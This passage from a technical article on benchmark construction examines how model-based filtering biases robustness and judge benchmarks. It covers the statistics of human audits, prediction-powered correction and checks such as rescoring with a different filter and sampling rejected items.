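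For HLE-Rolling, the organisers also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from their private set. Unlike correcting answers, which makes a score more accurate, replacing easy questions changes what the benchmark measures, so a model's scores on the old and new versions are not directly comparable. If the organisers judged "easy" by what current models can answer, they repeated the original filtering with newer models.

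## Dividing the work between models and people on a fixed budget

On the same budget, a builder can have a filter model screen a very large pool or have people check a small part of it. The large set gives precise scores that may be biased, while the small set gives noisier scores that are usually less biased. Expected squared error puts both problems on one scale:

expected squared error = bias² + variance / *n*

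Here *n* is the number of items, and the variance is that of a single item's score. When answers are either right or wrong, the variance equals accuracy × (1 − accuracy), which is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for a model with 70% accuracy.

Suppose automatic filtering leaves 50,000 items and shifts this model's score by 3 points. The squared bias is 0.03² = 0.0009, and the sampling variance is 0.21 / 50,000 = 0.0000042. The typical error is the square root of their sum, 0.0301, or about 3 points, and nearly all of it is bias. If people could pick out valid items without bias, a random sample of 233 would give about the same typical error, because 0.21 / 233 is also about 0.0009. With 80% of the pool valid, they would have to look at about 290 candidates.

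Doubling the filtered set to 100,000 items would barely help, because more data reduces only the sampling error. The filtered set also looks more trustworthy than it is, because its usual 95% confidence interval extends only 0.4 points either side of a score that is 3 points off. The interval for the 233 items is about 6 points either side, but it normally contains the true accuracy.

| Bias of the 50,000 filtered items | Unbiased human-checked items with the same typical error |
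|---|---|
| 5 points | 84 |
| 3 points | 233 |
| 1 point | about 2,000 |
| 0.5 points | about 7,200 |

A builder can't know in advance which row of this table applies, because measuring the bias requires human labels. The table also holds only if people introduce no bias, but the history of ImageNet-v2 shows that they can.

### When a small human-checked set is too small

A sample of 233 items, with a typical error of 3 points, is large enough to tell a fragile model from a robust one but too small for results on individual classes. With 100 classes, it has only about two items per class. Even ImageNet-Vid-Robust averages only 37 anchor frames for each of its 30 classes. At 70% accuracy, the 95% interval for a class with 37 frames is 15 points either side. Narrowing it to 5 points either side takes about 320 items per class, or 32,000 for 100 classes. Rare classes are the worst affected because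 a random sample may contain none of their items.

Close comparisons between models also need more items. When two models answer the same items, only the items that exactly one model gets right affect the difference between their scores. Mania and colleagues compared ImageNet classifiers and found that a typical pair had about 15% of such items. At that rate, with 233 items, the two scores would have to differ by about 5 points before the builder could rule out chance. Detecting a 1-point difference would take about 5,800 items.

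This limit affected the video benchmarks too, despite their size. Shankar and colleagues found that accuracy fell by 12.3 points for a classifier trained to locate and name objects, and by 15.1 points for a similar one trained only to name them. They had accepted more than 21,000 pairs of frames for that benchmark, but the pairs came from only 1,109 videos, and the difference between the classifiers was well within the margin of error.

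A large filtered set can be better for such comparisons when both models resemble the filter model to the same degree, because the bias will probably raise both scores equally and cancel out of the difference. The bias doesn't cancel when one model is much closer to the filter, as with models A and B, whose filtered scores differed by 11 points although they were equally accurate.

### What the labour costs

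If a reviewer needs five seconds to judge a pair of video frames, the 71,660 pairs that Shankar and colleagues reviewed would take about 100 hours. Their joint second review of the 13,763 rejected pairs would add about 76 hours if all four annotators spent another five seconds on each pair. It would take less time if they judged each bad anchor frame once, rather than again for every neighbouring frame paired with it.

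Five seconds may be too low an estimate. The clearest published figure comes from *iWorld-Bench* (Fang, Lei and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models that generate video in response to a user's actions. Ten volunteers spent about 1,200 hours inspecting 71,380 video clips, or roughly a minute per clip. Their job was bigger because each clip came with a description of the scene, its weather or lighting, and a long list of visible objects. At that pace, the video-frame review would also have taken about 1,200 hours.

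Machine labels are much cheaper than human ones. Fang and colleagues paid about $518 for GPT-4o to label all 330,000 clips in their collection and about $2,800 for three other models to check the labels. For text, *JudgeLM* (2023) reports spending about $4,000 on 100,000 judgments by GPT-4.

| Work | Published total | Per item |
|---|---|---|
| People checking scene labels (Fang and colleagues) | about 1,200 hours for 71,380 clips | about 1 minute |
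| GPT-4o writing scene labels (Fang and colleagues) | $518 for 330,000 clips | 0.16 cents |
| Three models checking those labels (Fang and colleagues) | $2,800 for 330,000 clips | 0.85 cents |
| GPT-4 judging text (*JudgeLM*) | $4,000 for 100,000 judgments | 4 cents |

At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, a human judgment costs about 3 cents if it takes five seconds and 33 cents if it takes a minute. Fang and colleagues paid about 0.3 cents for one model's judgment of a clip, so a person would cost roughly 10 to 120 times as much. Crowdworkers can cost far less when the task is simple. Engstrom and colleagues paid them to pick pictures out of a grid, at rates that work out to under half a cent per vote.

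By these figures, full review is feasible for more projects than builders tend to assume. Dünkel and colleagues generated 420,000 pictures. At five seconds each, one person could look at all of them in about 580 hours, or 15 weeks of full-time work. By comparison, training the adapters and generating the pictures took about 2,350 hours of graphics-processor time. At a minute per picture, however, the review would take 7,000 hours.

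### Deciding what people see

Having people review every candidate keeps a filter model's blind spots out of the benchmark. The main drawback is that the builder can only use as many candidates as people have time to judge. Reviewers' own mistakes can also remain in the benchmark, especially where one person's approval is enough to include an item.

#### Models pass the easy items

Benchmark builders can save time by letting models accept the easy items and sending people the rest. Dünkel and colleagues did this for the labelled set they used to choose their filter. Of 24,000 generated pictures, automatic checks dropped about 6,200 and accepted about 15,100 as easy, which left 2,700 for students to label.

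At five seconds a picture, with two students judging each, labelling 2,700 pictures would take 7.5 hours, compared with 67 hours for all 24,000. This would save about 60 hours, but nobody looked at the other 21,300 pictures. If 1% of the roughly 15,000 easy ones were invalid, about 150 invalid pictures were accepted without anyone checking them. The 6,200 dropped pictures probably included some valid ones.

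For a robustness benchmark, losing valid pictures is the more serious error, because the ones that models fail on are those the benchmark most needs. A builder can avoid this loss by letting models accept pictures but never reject them. People then review every picture the models don't accept. The remaining risk is that a model accepts an invalid picture with high confidence.

#### People review disagreements

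Fang and colleagues sent people the clips on which models disagreed. GPT-4o labelled each clip, then three models from other developers (Gemini 3.0 Flash, Qwen-VL-Max and Kimi-K2.5) each checked whether the labels were accurate. The labels stood if all three answered yes. If any answered no, the clip went to a person, which is a stricter rule than a majority vote.

The three models agreed on 81.4% of the clips, about 268,600. People inspected the other 61,380 and corrected 6.35% of them, about 3,900. They inspected about 16 disputed clips for each one they corrected, which took about a quarter of an hour at the average pace. Checking all 330,000 clips at that pace would have taken much longer in total, about 5,500 hours.

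This check covered only descriptions of scenes. Models may disagree more or less often about whether two frames look the same to a person.

Builders of text benchmarks use similar designs. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) had three language models vote on the correct label for each item and kept the items whose labels matched the vote. To avoid the bias of relying only on models, a person then judged a random 500 of the mismatched items as correct, wrong or ambiguous. That sample can show how many good items the models rejected, but not which wrong labels they endorsed, because the person saw only mismatches.

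| Design | What people see | What can go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Full review | Every candidate | Mistakes by the reviewers |
| Models pass the easy items | Items the models find doubtful | Invalid items that look easy to the models |
| Review on disagreement | Items the models dispute | Errors that all the models share |

### Auditing the items that nobody disputes

Agreement between models is strong evidence that a label is correct only if the models make different mistakes. Suppose each of three models wrongly approves 10% of the bad labels. If their mistakes are independent, all three approve one bad label in 1,000. If they always make the same mistakes, all three approve one in ten, and sending disputed items to people catches no more bad labels.

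Adding models helps less than one might expect. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) gave 32 language models three sets of questions about whether one statement follows from another. The models' errors coincided so often that all 32 were worth only about two independent votes. A unanimous panel of three models may therefore be worth little more than a single model.

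The only way to find errors that all the models share is to have people check a random sample of the unanimous items. Suppose they check 300 and find no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of seeing none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The builder can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. After *n* checks that find no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3/*n*.

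Even an upper limit of 1% would allow nearly 2,700 errors in a set of 268,600 clips. Dünkel and colleagues found 3 invalid pictures in a random check of 300, which by the same standard is compatible with a true rate as high as 2.6%.

Fang and colleagues checked 10,000 of the unanimous clips, and every one passed. If those clips were a random sample, the error rate would be below 0.03%, or about 80 of all the unanimous clips. But the researchers call these only spot checks and don't say how they chose the clips.

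The perfect result also raises doubt about how closely the reviewers looked. Each clip's labels included a long list of objects, and careful reviewers would normally question at least a few in 10,000, even if only by mistake. A builder can test this by mixing deliberately wrong labels into the audit and counting how many the reviewers catch.

The audit should also cover unanimously rejected items, because checking accepted items shows how many invalid ones remain but not how many valid ones were discarded.

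#### Why every item needs a chance of review

There is also a formal reason to audit undisputed items. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, combine cheap and expensive verdicts by averaging this quantity over all items:

*G* + (*H* − *G*) × *ξ*/*π*

*G* is the model's verdict and *H* is the person's. *π* is the chance that the item goes to a person, and *ξ* is 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. If an item with a 10% chance of review is reviewed, its correction is multiplied by ten, because it represents about ten similar items, nine of them unreviewed. The average is unbiased as long as *π* is above zero for every item. If unanimous items have no chance of review, their errors stay in the result because no reviewed item can represent them.

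*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (November 2026) concludes that a leaderboard's statistics are invalid without some randomly sampled human judgments, however good the model judge is. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (November 2026) describes a test in which all the model judges failed together on about 8% of the items. The method's results remained statistically valid because they depended on random human audits, not on the judges' accuracy.

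Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues also calculate what share of items to send to people. If every item has the same chance of review, the best share is

*π* = √[ (model's cost / person's cost) × *D* / (*V* − *D*) ]

For yes-or-no verdicts, *D* is the share of items on which the model and the person disagree, and *V* is the variance of the person's verdicts. Suppose a builder wants to estimate what share of a pool is valid, and the true share is 80%, which makes *V* 0.16. If the model costs a hundredth as much as a person, the best share for the person to review is 7% when the two disagree on 5% of the items, and 17% when they disagree on 12%.

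As *D* approaches *V*, the formula sends everything to people, which can happen even with a filter that seems accurate. At most about 8% of Dünkel and colleagues' labelled pictures were out of class, so *V* was at most about 0.07, but their combined filter was wrong on 12%. Taken at face value, its verdicts would not help to estimate the valid share.

Reviewing more of the items that the model is likely to misjudge is more efficient, but it requires a good estimate of the model's uncertainty. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) grouped a question-answering system's answers by automatic score and assigned human labels according to how uncertain the scores seemed. The top group had scores close to 1, so the number of labels it received fell from 25 to 5, but people accepted only 77% of its answers. The expected squared error for that system was 72% higher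 than when each group received labels in proportion to its size.

### Correcting the filter with a random human sample

Besides estimating how many errors a filter makes, a random sample can correct the scores. The quantity of interest is a model's error rate on valid items:

error among valid items = P(valid and wrong) / P(valid)

"Wrong" here means that the evaluated model gets the item wrong. The filter gives a first estimate of each part from the whole candidate pool. People then judge a random sample, and the builder adds the average difference between their verdicts and the filter's:

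corrected figure = filter's figure + average of (human verdict − filter's verdict)

Suppose the filter marks 70% of the candidates as valid, and the evaluated model gets 7% of all candidates both marked valid and wrong. Its measured error rate is 7/70, or 10%. People then judge 1,000 random candidates, of which the filter had marked 700 as valid. They mark 760 as valid, and the model is wrong on 120 of those instead of 70. The differences are 6 and 5 points:

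(7 + 5)% / (70 + 6)% = 12/76 = 15.8%

The filter rejected a net 60 valid items in the sample, and the model fails on 50 of them, so the model's error rate is more than 50% higher than it seemed.

The sample has to come from the whole pool, because a sample of only the items that the filter kept would contain none of its false rejections. The builder should also publish the sampled items with their human labels. The correction is different for each model, and later researchers can calculate it for a new model only if they can run that model on the rejected items too. The correction repairs only the overall score, and the benchmark still lacks most of the wrongly rejected items.

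#### Prediction-powered inference

This correction is an application of prediction-powered inference, a method that combines many cheap predictions with a small set of trusted labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for science in general, with examples such as protein structures, and they note that the version for averages was already known in survey sampling. Its 95% confidence interval is the corrected average plus or minus

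1.96 × √( variance of (human − model) / *n* + variance of model / *N* )

*n* is the number of items that people labelled, and *N* is the number that only the model labelled. If *N* is large, the second term is close to zero, and the interval's width depends on how much the differences between human and model verdicts vary. Errors that vary unpredictably from item to item widen the interval, but a model that is always 5 points too high does not, because the offset can be estimated from the human-labelled sample.

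The method makes no assumption about the model's accuracy, but the basic version assumes that the labelled and unlabelled items come from the same distribution and that the model is independent of both. The labelled set of Dünkel and colleagues would violate both assumptions, because people labelled only the hard pictures and the researchers used those labels to set the filter's thresholds. The researchers would need a new random sample for a correction.

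When the predictions are poor, the original method can give wider confidence intervals than the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by weighting the predictions by how informative they are, so useless predictions get a weight near zero.

There is another way to make the correction. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes the uncorrected figure as

share accepted = *θ* × *q*₁ + (1 − *θ*) × (1 − *q*₀)

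where *θ* is the true share, *q*₁ is how often the model accepts what people accept, and *q*₀ is how often it rejects what people reject. If 80% of a pool is valid and both rates are 88%, the filter accepts only 72.8%. With human labels to estimate the two rates, a builder can solve the equation for *θ*. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction based on these rates, but finds it more precise than human labels alone only for some combinations of *q*₀, *q*₁ and *θ*.

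Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, decides how many human labels to collect by treating the work as a two-stage study. A model rates every item, people rate a subsample, and a formula gives the sample sizes needed to detect a difference of a chosen size. The design assigns more human ratings to the kinds of items for which the model predicts those ratings poorly.

### How many human labels a model can save

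Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a model judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, correcting its judgments with human labels can at most halve the number of human labels needed. This limit holds however many items the judge labels.

Their proof starts from the correlation *ρ* between the human verdicts and the judge's. With the best possible correction, each human label is worth at most 1/(1 − *ρ*²) human labels used without the judge. They then show that *ρ*² cannot exceed one half when the judge agrees with people no more often than the evaluated model is right.

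Suppose a model gets 10% of the items wrong, and a judge flags all of these failures plus an equal number of correct answers. The judge agrees with people on 90% of the items, but half of the failures it reports are false alarms. *ρ*² is then 0.44, so 1,000 human labels are worth 1,800. If the judge raised false alarms on only 2% of the items, the same 1,000 labels would be worth about 5,400.

A high rate of agreement does not guarantee a gain. A judge that marks every answer as right agrees with people 95% of the time about a model that scores 95%, but it gives no information about which answers are wrong. Dorner and colleagues calculate that, without correction, a judge that agrees with people on 99% of the items for every model can reliably rank only models whose true scores differ by more than 2 points.

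The limit depends on several assumptions:

- Each item has a score of right or wrong, from both the person and the judge.
- The human labels come from a uniform random sample.
- The corrected estimate is unbiased and uses only the scores, not the content of the items.
- The judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right.

In tests on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, the gain was often well below a factor of two. With right-or-wrong verdicts, the gain exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead raised the gain somewhat. It then slightly exceeded two for a model about 5% less accurate than the judge, but not for models near or above the judge's level.

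#### Does the limit apply to screening?

A filter model's task is often easier than the evaluated model's. The filter may only have to confirm that a picture shows the labelled dog, while the evaluated model has to choose among 1,000 classes. Dorner and colleagues accept that gains above a factor of two are possible when judging is substantially easier than performing the task.

The filter helps in the example with 1,000 sampled candidates. If the 60 false rejections are its only mistakes and the pool is very large, the corrected error rate has a standard error of about 0.8 points, compared with 1.3 points for the human labels alone. Matching that precision without the filter would take nearly 3,000 labels. The filter helps this much because it is wrong on only 6% of the candidates, whereas the evaluated model fails on 15.8% of the valid ones. It would help much less for a model that fails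 on 2%, so a builder who keeps an old filter should expect it to become less useful as models improve.

Dorner and colleagues point out that the limit also applies to human judges. If the majority vote of crowdworkers is less accurate than the evaluated model, even a large number of their votes can at most halve the number of expert labels needed. Crowdworkers often confuse dog breeds or snakes, so their majority vote could well be less accurate than the model on these images.

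#### Later results

Later work has tested designs outside the limit's assumptions but has not overturned the limit. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) tested a model judge on the R-Judge benchmark and found it was off by about 13 points. The correction removed this bias and made the confidence intervals 16% to 20% narrower than with human labels alone. Because an interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, this narrowing is equivalent to having about 1.4 to 1.6 times as many human labels, which is within the limit.

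Using the automatic scores to choose the sample can gain more than using them to correct the final average. Liu, Zou and colleagues sorted the items into ten groups by score, sampled each group in proportion to its size and averaged only the human labels. Simple sampling had 1.07 to 1.62 times the expected squared error of this method for people's preferences between chatbot answers, and nearly three times for some systems that answer questions and cite evidence. Gains that large are outside the theorem's assumptions, because the sample is not uniform and checking a citation is probably easier than finding the answer.

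When items were already sampled by score, even the best possible linear correction reduced the error by only another 1.0% to 5.3%. Sampling by score and correcting by score seem to use much of the same information, so a builder who does the first may not need the second. The sampling groups can be too small, however. With 100 labels for one dataset, ten groups per kind of task left most groups with only two labels, and five groups worked better.

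The simplest version would be to group all the candidates by the filter's score, including those it would reject, and have people judge a random sample from each group. This estimates each system's score without assuming the filter is right, and ensures that people check some of the items with the most confident filter scores. It may still not rank the systems any better. Liu, Zou and colleagues found that a method with a smaller error on each system's score could be worse at picking the best system, because a ranking depends on the differences between scores.

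## Checking a finished benchmark for filtering bias

Someone who wants to use a benchmark built by others can rarely repeat the whole screening, but five checks can show whether the screening favoured some models. They are listed below from least to most demanding. The first requires only the published description, and the last requires items that the builders discarded.

### Which models touched the data

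A reader can start by listing every model that generated, edited, labelled or filtered the items, and marking those that the benchmark also scores. Close relatives of the listed models count too, because they tend to share errors. An overlap is a reason to doubt the marked models' scores, though it doesn't prove that they are biased.

Three language benchmarks have such overlaps. Not all test robustness, but their builders faced the same screening problems. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) removes a necessary detail from data-science tasks, such as which column to predict, and tests whether AI agents notice. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests language models as judges. Each item is a pair of conversations, one with a planted flaw, and the judge has to pick the better conversation, locate the flaw and name its type. *CITBench* (Nan, Gu and colleagues,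 2026) tests models on table processing, such as matching the rows of two tables or filling in missing values.

| Benchmark | Models that made or screened items | Scored models among them or their relatives |
|---|---|---|
| Ambig-DS | Claude Opus 4.7 edited and checked tasks | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| RankJudge | GPT-5.5 wrote and verified conversations | GPT-5.5 and its relatives |
| CITBench | Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote tasks; six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved them | Five of the six solvers |
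| CNS-Bench | CLIP and DINOv2 filtered pictures | More than a dozen CLIP and DINOv2 models |

A builder can test whether a finding depends on overlap between the filtering and evaluated models by leaving out the related models. When Stoisser and colleagues did this, all four agents from other developers still did worse on the ambiguous tasks. The general finding therefore doesn't depend on Claude Haiku 4.5, but the overlap could still affect how that agent ranks against the others.

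#### Does CITBench's rule avoid filtering bias?

Nan and colleagues had six models solve each candidate task. They kept a task only if more than a third of the solvers produced the same table and at least one failed, so between three and five had to agree. The lower limit works as a cleaning filter and the upper limit as an adversarial one.

They say this procedure eliminates filtering bias. They argue that agreement between models from different developers confirms the answer, and that the tasks with too little agreement were ambiguously worded rather than too hard. They also fixed the mix of task types in advance so the filter could not change it. Three graduate students checked the wording of the tasks and compared every answer with the requirements, cell by cell.

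The human check protects well against invalid tasks, but it could not restore valid tasks that the model-based filtering had already removed. Holding the mix of task types constant does not keep difficulty constant within each type. The claim about ambiguous wording would be the best defence, but Nan and colleagues give neither a count nor a sample of the rejected tasks. The claim also doesn't cover the tasks that the rule removes because all six models solved them.

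The solvers are not fully independent either. Two are Claude models, and one of those wrote the tasks, so a task can pass with the agreement of just one model from another developer.

A calculation shows how the rule could bias scores. Suppose the six solvers and a seventh, outside model are equally accurate, make independent errors and give the same answers when retested. Suppose also that solvers produce matching tables only when they are right.

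| True accuracy of all seven models | Solvers' average score on kept tasks | Outside model's score on kept tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 79% | 90% |
| 70% | 69% | 70% |
| 30% | 55% | 30% |

The rule puts the solvers at a disadvantage on easy tasks and at an advantage on hard ones. The published scores show a similar pattern for two Google models, Gemini 3 Pro, which was a solver, and Gemini 3 Flash, which was not. Flash completed 87.9% of the simplest tasks and Pro 82.4%, while on tasks with many steps Flash completed 17.1% and Pro 31.9%. But Pro may simply be better at long tasks.

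The results on multi-step tasks are also hard to reconcile with the rule. If at least three of six solvers succeed on every kept task, their average score should be at least 50%. The five solvers in the published results completed 21% to 37% of these tasks. Even if the sixth, Claude Opus 4.5, had completed them all, the average would be 43%.

One possible explanation is that the models' answers vary between runs. Some tasks would then have passed because three solvers happened to succeed, much as some ImageNet-v2 pictures passed because they happened to get enough votes. The students may also have corrected some answers after the filter ran. The procedure is good evidence that most of the kept tasks are valid, but it does not support the claim that the benchmark is free of filtering bias.

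### Whether the rankings survive a different filter

The most direct test for filtering bias is to filter the same candidate examples with another developer's model and score all the evaluated models again. If the ranking stays the same, the choice between those two filters matters little. If a model's rank depends on whether a related model did the filtering, as it did when Phang and colleagues compared 18 adversarial filters, the ranking partly reflects the filter.

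Stoisser and colleagues did the first half of this test. They screened 149 candidate tasks and kept 112 after human review. They then had models from three developers apply the same checklist, and compared each model's decisions to keep or reject tasks with the human-reviewed decisions. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with 85% of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro with 81% and GPT-5.4 with 80%.

These figures are less impressive than they look. If the comparison covered all 149 candidates, a screen that accepted everything would have agreed with 75% of the decisions. Claude's lead over GPT-5.4 is about seven tasks, which could be due to chance. Claude had helped with the original screening, and if its verdicts influenced the reviewers, that could also explain the lead.

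Agreement rates also combine the two kinds of screening error. At 80% agreement, GPT-5.4 would have made about 30 wrong decisions. It could have rejected 30 valid tasks, or accepted 30 of the 37 that people rejected. A builder should report the two errors separately, then score the agents on the set that each model would have kept.

Tang and colleagues rescored their judges on conversations written by Claude Opus 4.7 instead of GPT-5.5. They generated 150 new pairs and applied the same verification checks, which left 107 usable pairs. GPT-5.5 fell from second place to seventh, and Claude Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The other 19 judges stayed in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.979, where 1 would mean an identical order.

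The exact ranks are uncertain with so few pairs, but both changes favour the model that wrote the conversations. A builder could measure filtering bias the same way, by keeping the conversations and replacing the verifier.

### Whether scores break from the trend

A reader without access to the candidates can plot each model's benchmark score against its accuracy on an ordinary test. A sharp bend at the filter model's accuracy, like the one in the ImageNet-A results, is strong evidence that an adversarial filter shaped the scores. The lack of a bend is weaker evidence against bias, because using several filter models with different accuracies could spread the effect out.

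With a cleaning filter, it is more useful to look for relatives of the filter model that score better than other models of the same ordinary accuracy. The results of Dünkel and colleagues allow such a comparison for DINOv2, which helped to filter their generated pictures:

| Model | ImageNet | Unaltered generated pictures | Most severe change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, large | 86.4% | 92% | 86% |
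| MAE, huge | 86.9% | 93% | 84% |
| ConvNeXt V2, huge | 86.2% | 94% | 84% |

DINOv2 is slightly behind on the unaltered pictures and ahead on the most severely changed ones, where a filter is likely to reject the most valid pictures. Filtering bias would produce this pattern, but DINOv2 may actually be more robust. This check can identify suspicious scores, but the rejected pictures are needed to tell which explanation is right.

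### How people score on the final items

People should answer both the original and the changed items without seeing the recorded answers. A drop in the models' accuracy is evidence of a weakness in the models only if people do about equally well on both sets, as trained labellers did on ImageNet and ImageNet-v2.

Having people confirm the recorded answers doesn't show whether they could have reached those answers themselves. The reviewers of CNS-Bench saw the class name, and those of RankJudge saw the intended flaw. Someone told that a blurred shape should be a saxophone may accept it as one even if they couldn't have recognised it unaided.

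A very high human score doesn't rule out filtering bias. If a cleaning filter removes many items that people find easy but models get wrong, people will still score close to 100% on the rest. If people do much better on the final items than on a random sample of valid candidates, the filter has also removed items that are hard for people.

### What the rejected items look like

The most informative check is to have people judge random samples of both the kept and the rejected items. Most benchmark builders check only the kept ones, as Dünkel and colleagues did when they found 3 invalid images among 300 from CNS-Bench.

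The observed rate is 1%, and the usual formula for a 95% interval gives

1% ± 1.96 × √(0.01 × 0.99 / 300) = 1% ± 1.1%

This interval includes impossible negative rates because the formula works poorly for rare events. An exact calculation gives 0.2% to 2.9%. If the true rate were 0.2%, only about 2.5% of such samples would contain three or more invalid pictures, and if it were 2.9%, about 2.5% would contain three or fewer. The finished set has 192,168 pictures, so it probably contains between about 400 and 5,600 invalid ones.

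The invalid pictures may not be spread evenly across the six levels of severity. A random sample of 300 has about 50 pictures at each level. If all three invalid pictures came from the most severe level, the observed rate there would be 6%, and invalid pictures could account for up to 6 points of ResNet-50's 18-point drop.

Dünkel and colleagues also checked whether the intended change was visible. People could clearly identify it in 84% of pictures at the most severe level but only 24% at scale 1.0, so many of the mild pictures test little more than ordinary recognition.

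#### The valid pictures that are missing

The interval of 0.2% to 2.9% covers only the kept pictures, so it would be the same whether none or half of the 227,832 discarded pictures were valid.

Suppose people judged 300 random pictures from the discarded ones and found 60 valid, or 20%. That would imply about 45,600 valid pictures in the whole discarded set, which is 19% of all the valid pictures. ResNet-50 averages 85% on the finished benchmark. If it got 30 of the 60 right, the estimated bias would be

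0.19 × (85% − 50%) = 6.7 points

ResNet-50's accuracy on all valid pictures would then be about 78%. The 95% margin of error is roughly 3 points, and most of it comes from having only 60 valid rejects in the sample. So another 300 judgments would be enough to detect a bias of this size, and the builder could use the same sample to correct the scores.

The sample should separate pictures that failed the filter from those that Dünkel and colleagues dropped because another picture in the same series failed. Pictures in the second group are more likely to be valid and easy, so mixing the two would hide how many hard pictures the filter itself rejects.

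#### An audit of the hardest items

Tang and colleagues looked at the items they were about to discard. Their automated checks had reduced 1,200 pairs of conversations to 821. They then removed 118 pairs that all 21 judges got right or all 21 got wrong, which left 703. They examined 120 of the 703 themselves and marked 17 as ambiguous or wrong. Most of the faulty pairs were among the hardest, so they removed the 17 and then the hardest 5% of the rest, another 34 pairs, leaving 652 in the published set.

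How many faulty pairs remain depends on how the 120 examined pairs were chosen. If they were a uniform random sample, as the main text says, the 583 unexamined pairs would contain about 83 faulty ones. Removing 34 pairs would leave at least 49 of these, or 7.5% of the published set. But the appendix says the examined pairs were already suspected of errors. If so, the other pairs are probably much cleaner.

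The auditors also saw the judges' verdicts. They first inspected the pairs that most judges had missed, and they skimmed those on which the judges agreed with the recorded answer. This finds errors efficiently, but it made the auditors more likely to find them in hard pairs, even if easy pairs contain just as many.

A separate experiment gives some support to the cut. Tang and colleagues trained a small model on pairs of different difficulty and tested it on pairs that the auditors had approved. When trained on the hardest fifth, the model scored less than half of what it scored when trained on the easiest three-fifths. Wrong labels would explain this, but so would correctly labelled pairs that are too hard for a small model to learn from.

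Tang and colleagues removed the hardest pairs based on how the 21 judges did, so the filtering depended on the same models the benchmark scored. A judge that could solve pairs the others missed would lose some of its advantage. The effect was small, since the same ten judges stayed on top when the hardest pairs were restored, and the rank correlation was at least 0.997. A robustness benchmark would also need a check on accuracy drops, because removing the hardest items can shrink the drop for every model without changing the ranking.

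Counts by category can help when the rejected items are unavailable. In 23 of the 34 hardest pairs, the flaw was that the assistant should have asked for clarification. The earlier screening filtered out disorganised answers more heavily. GPT-5.5 rejected 130 of the 174 pairs with this flaw at a single check, often because it found the supposedly muddled answer clear, and only 30 reached the published set. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence of how well judges detect disorganised answers.

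### What a builder should publish

Outsiders can do most of these checks only if the builder keeps the right records:

- **The candidate pool, or a random sample of it.** The sample should include rejected items and their human labels.
- **The reason for each rejection.** Separate codes for a wrong label, an unintended change, an ambiguous item and a low filter score would show whether one rule removed most of the hard items.
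- **Individual votes.** The builder should release each annotator's answers with an anonymous identifier, not just the totals.
- **Filter model versions and thresholds.** Other researchers need the exact model, prompt and cut-off to repeat the screening, along with the items used to set the cut-off.
- **Scores before and after screening.** Shankar and colleagues reported these for one classifier per benchmark, but a builder who uses a filter model should report them for several models, including at least one relative of the filter and one unrelated model.
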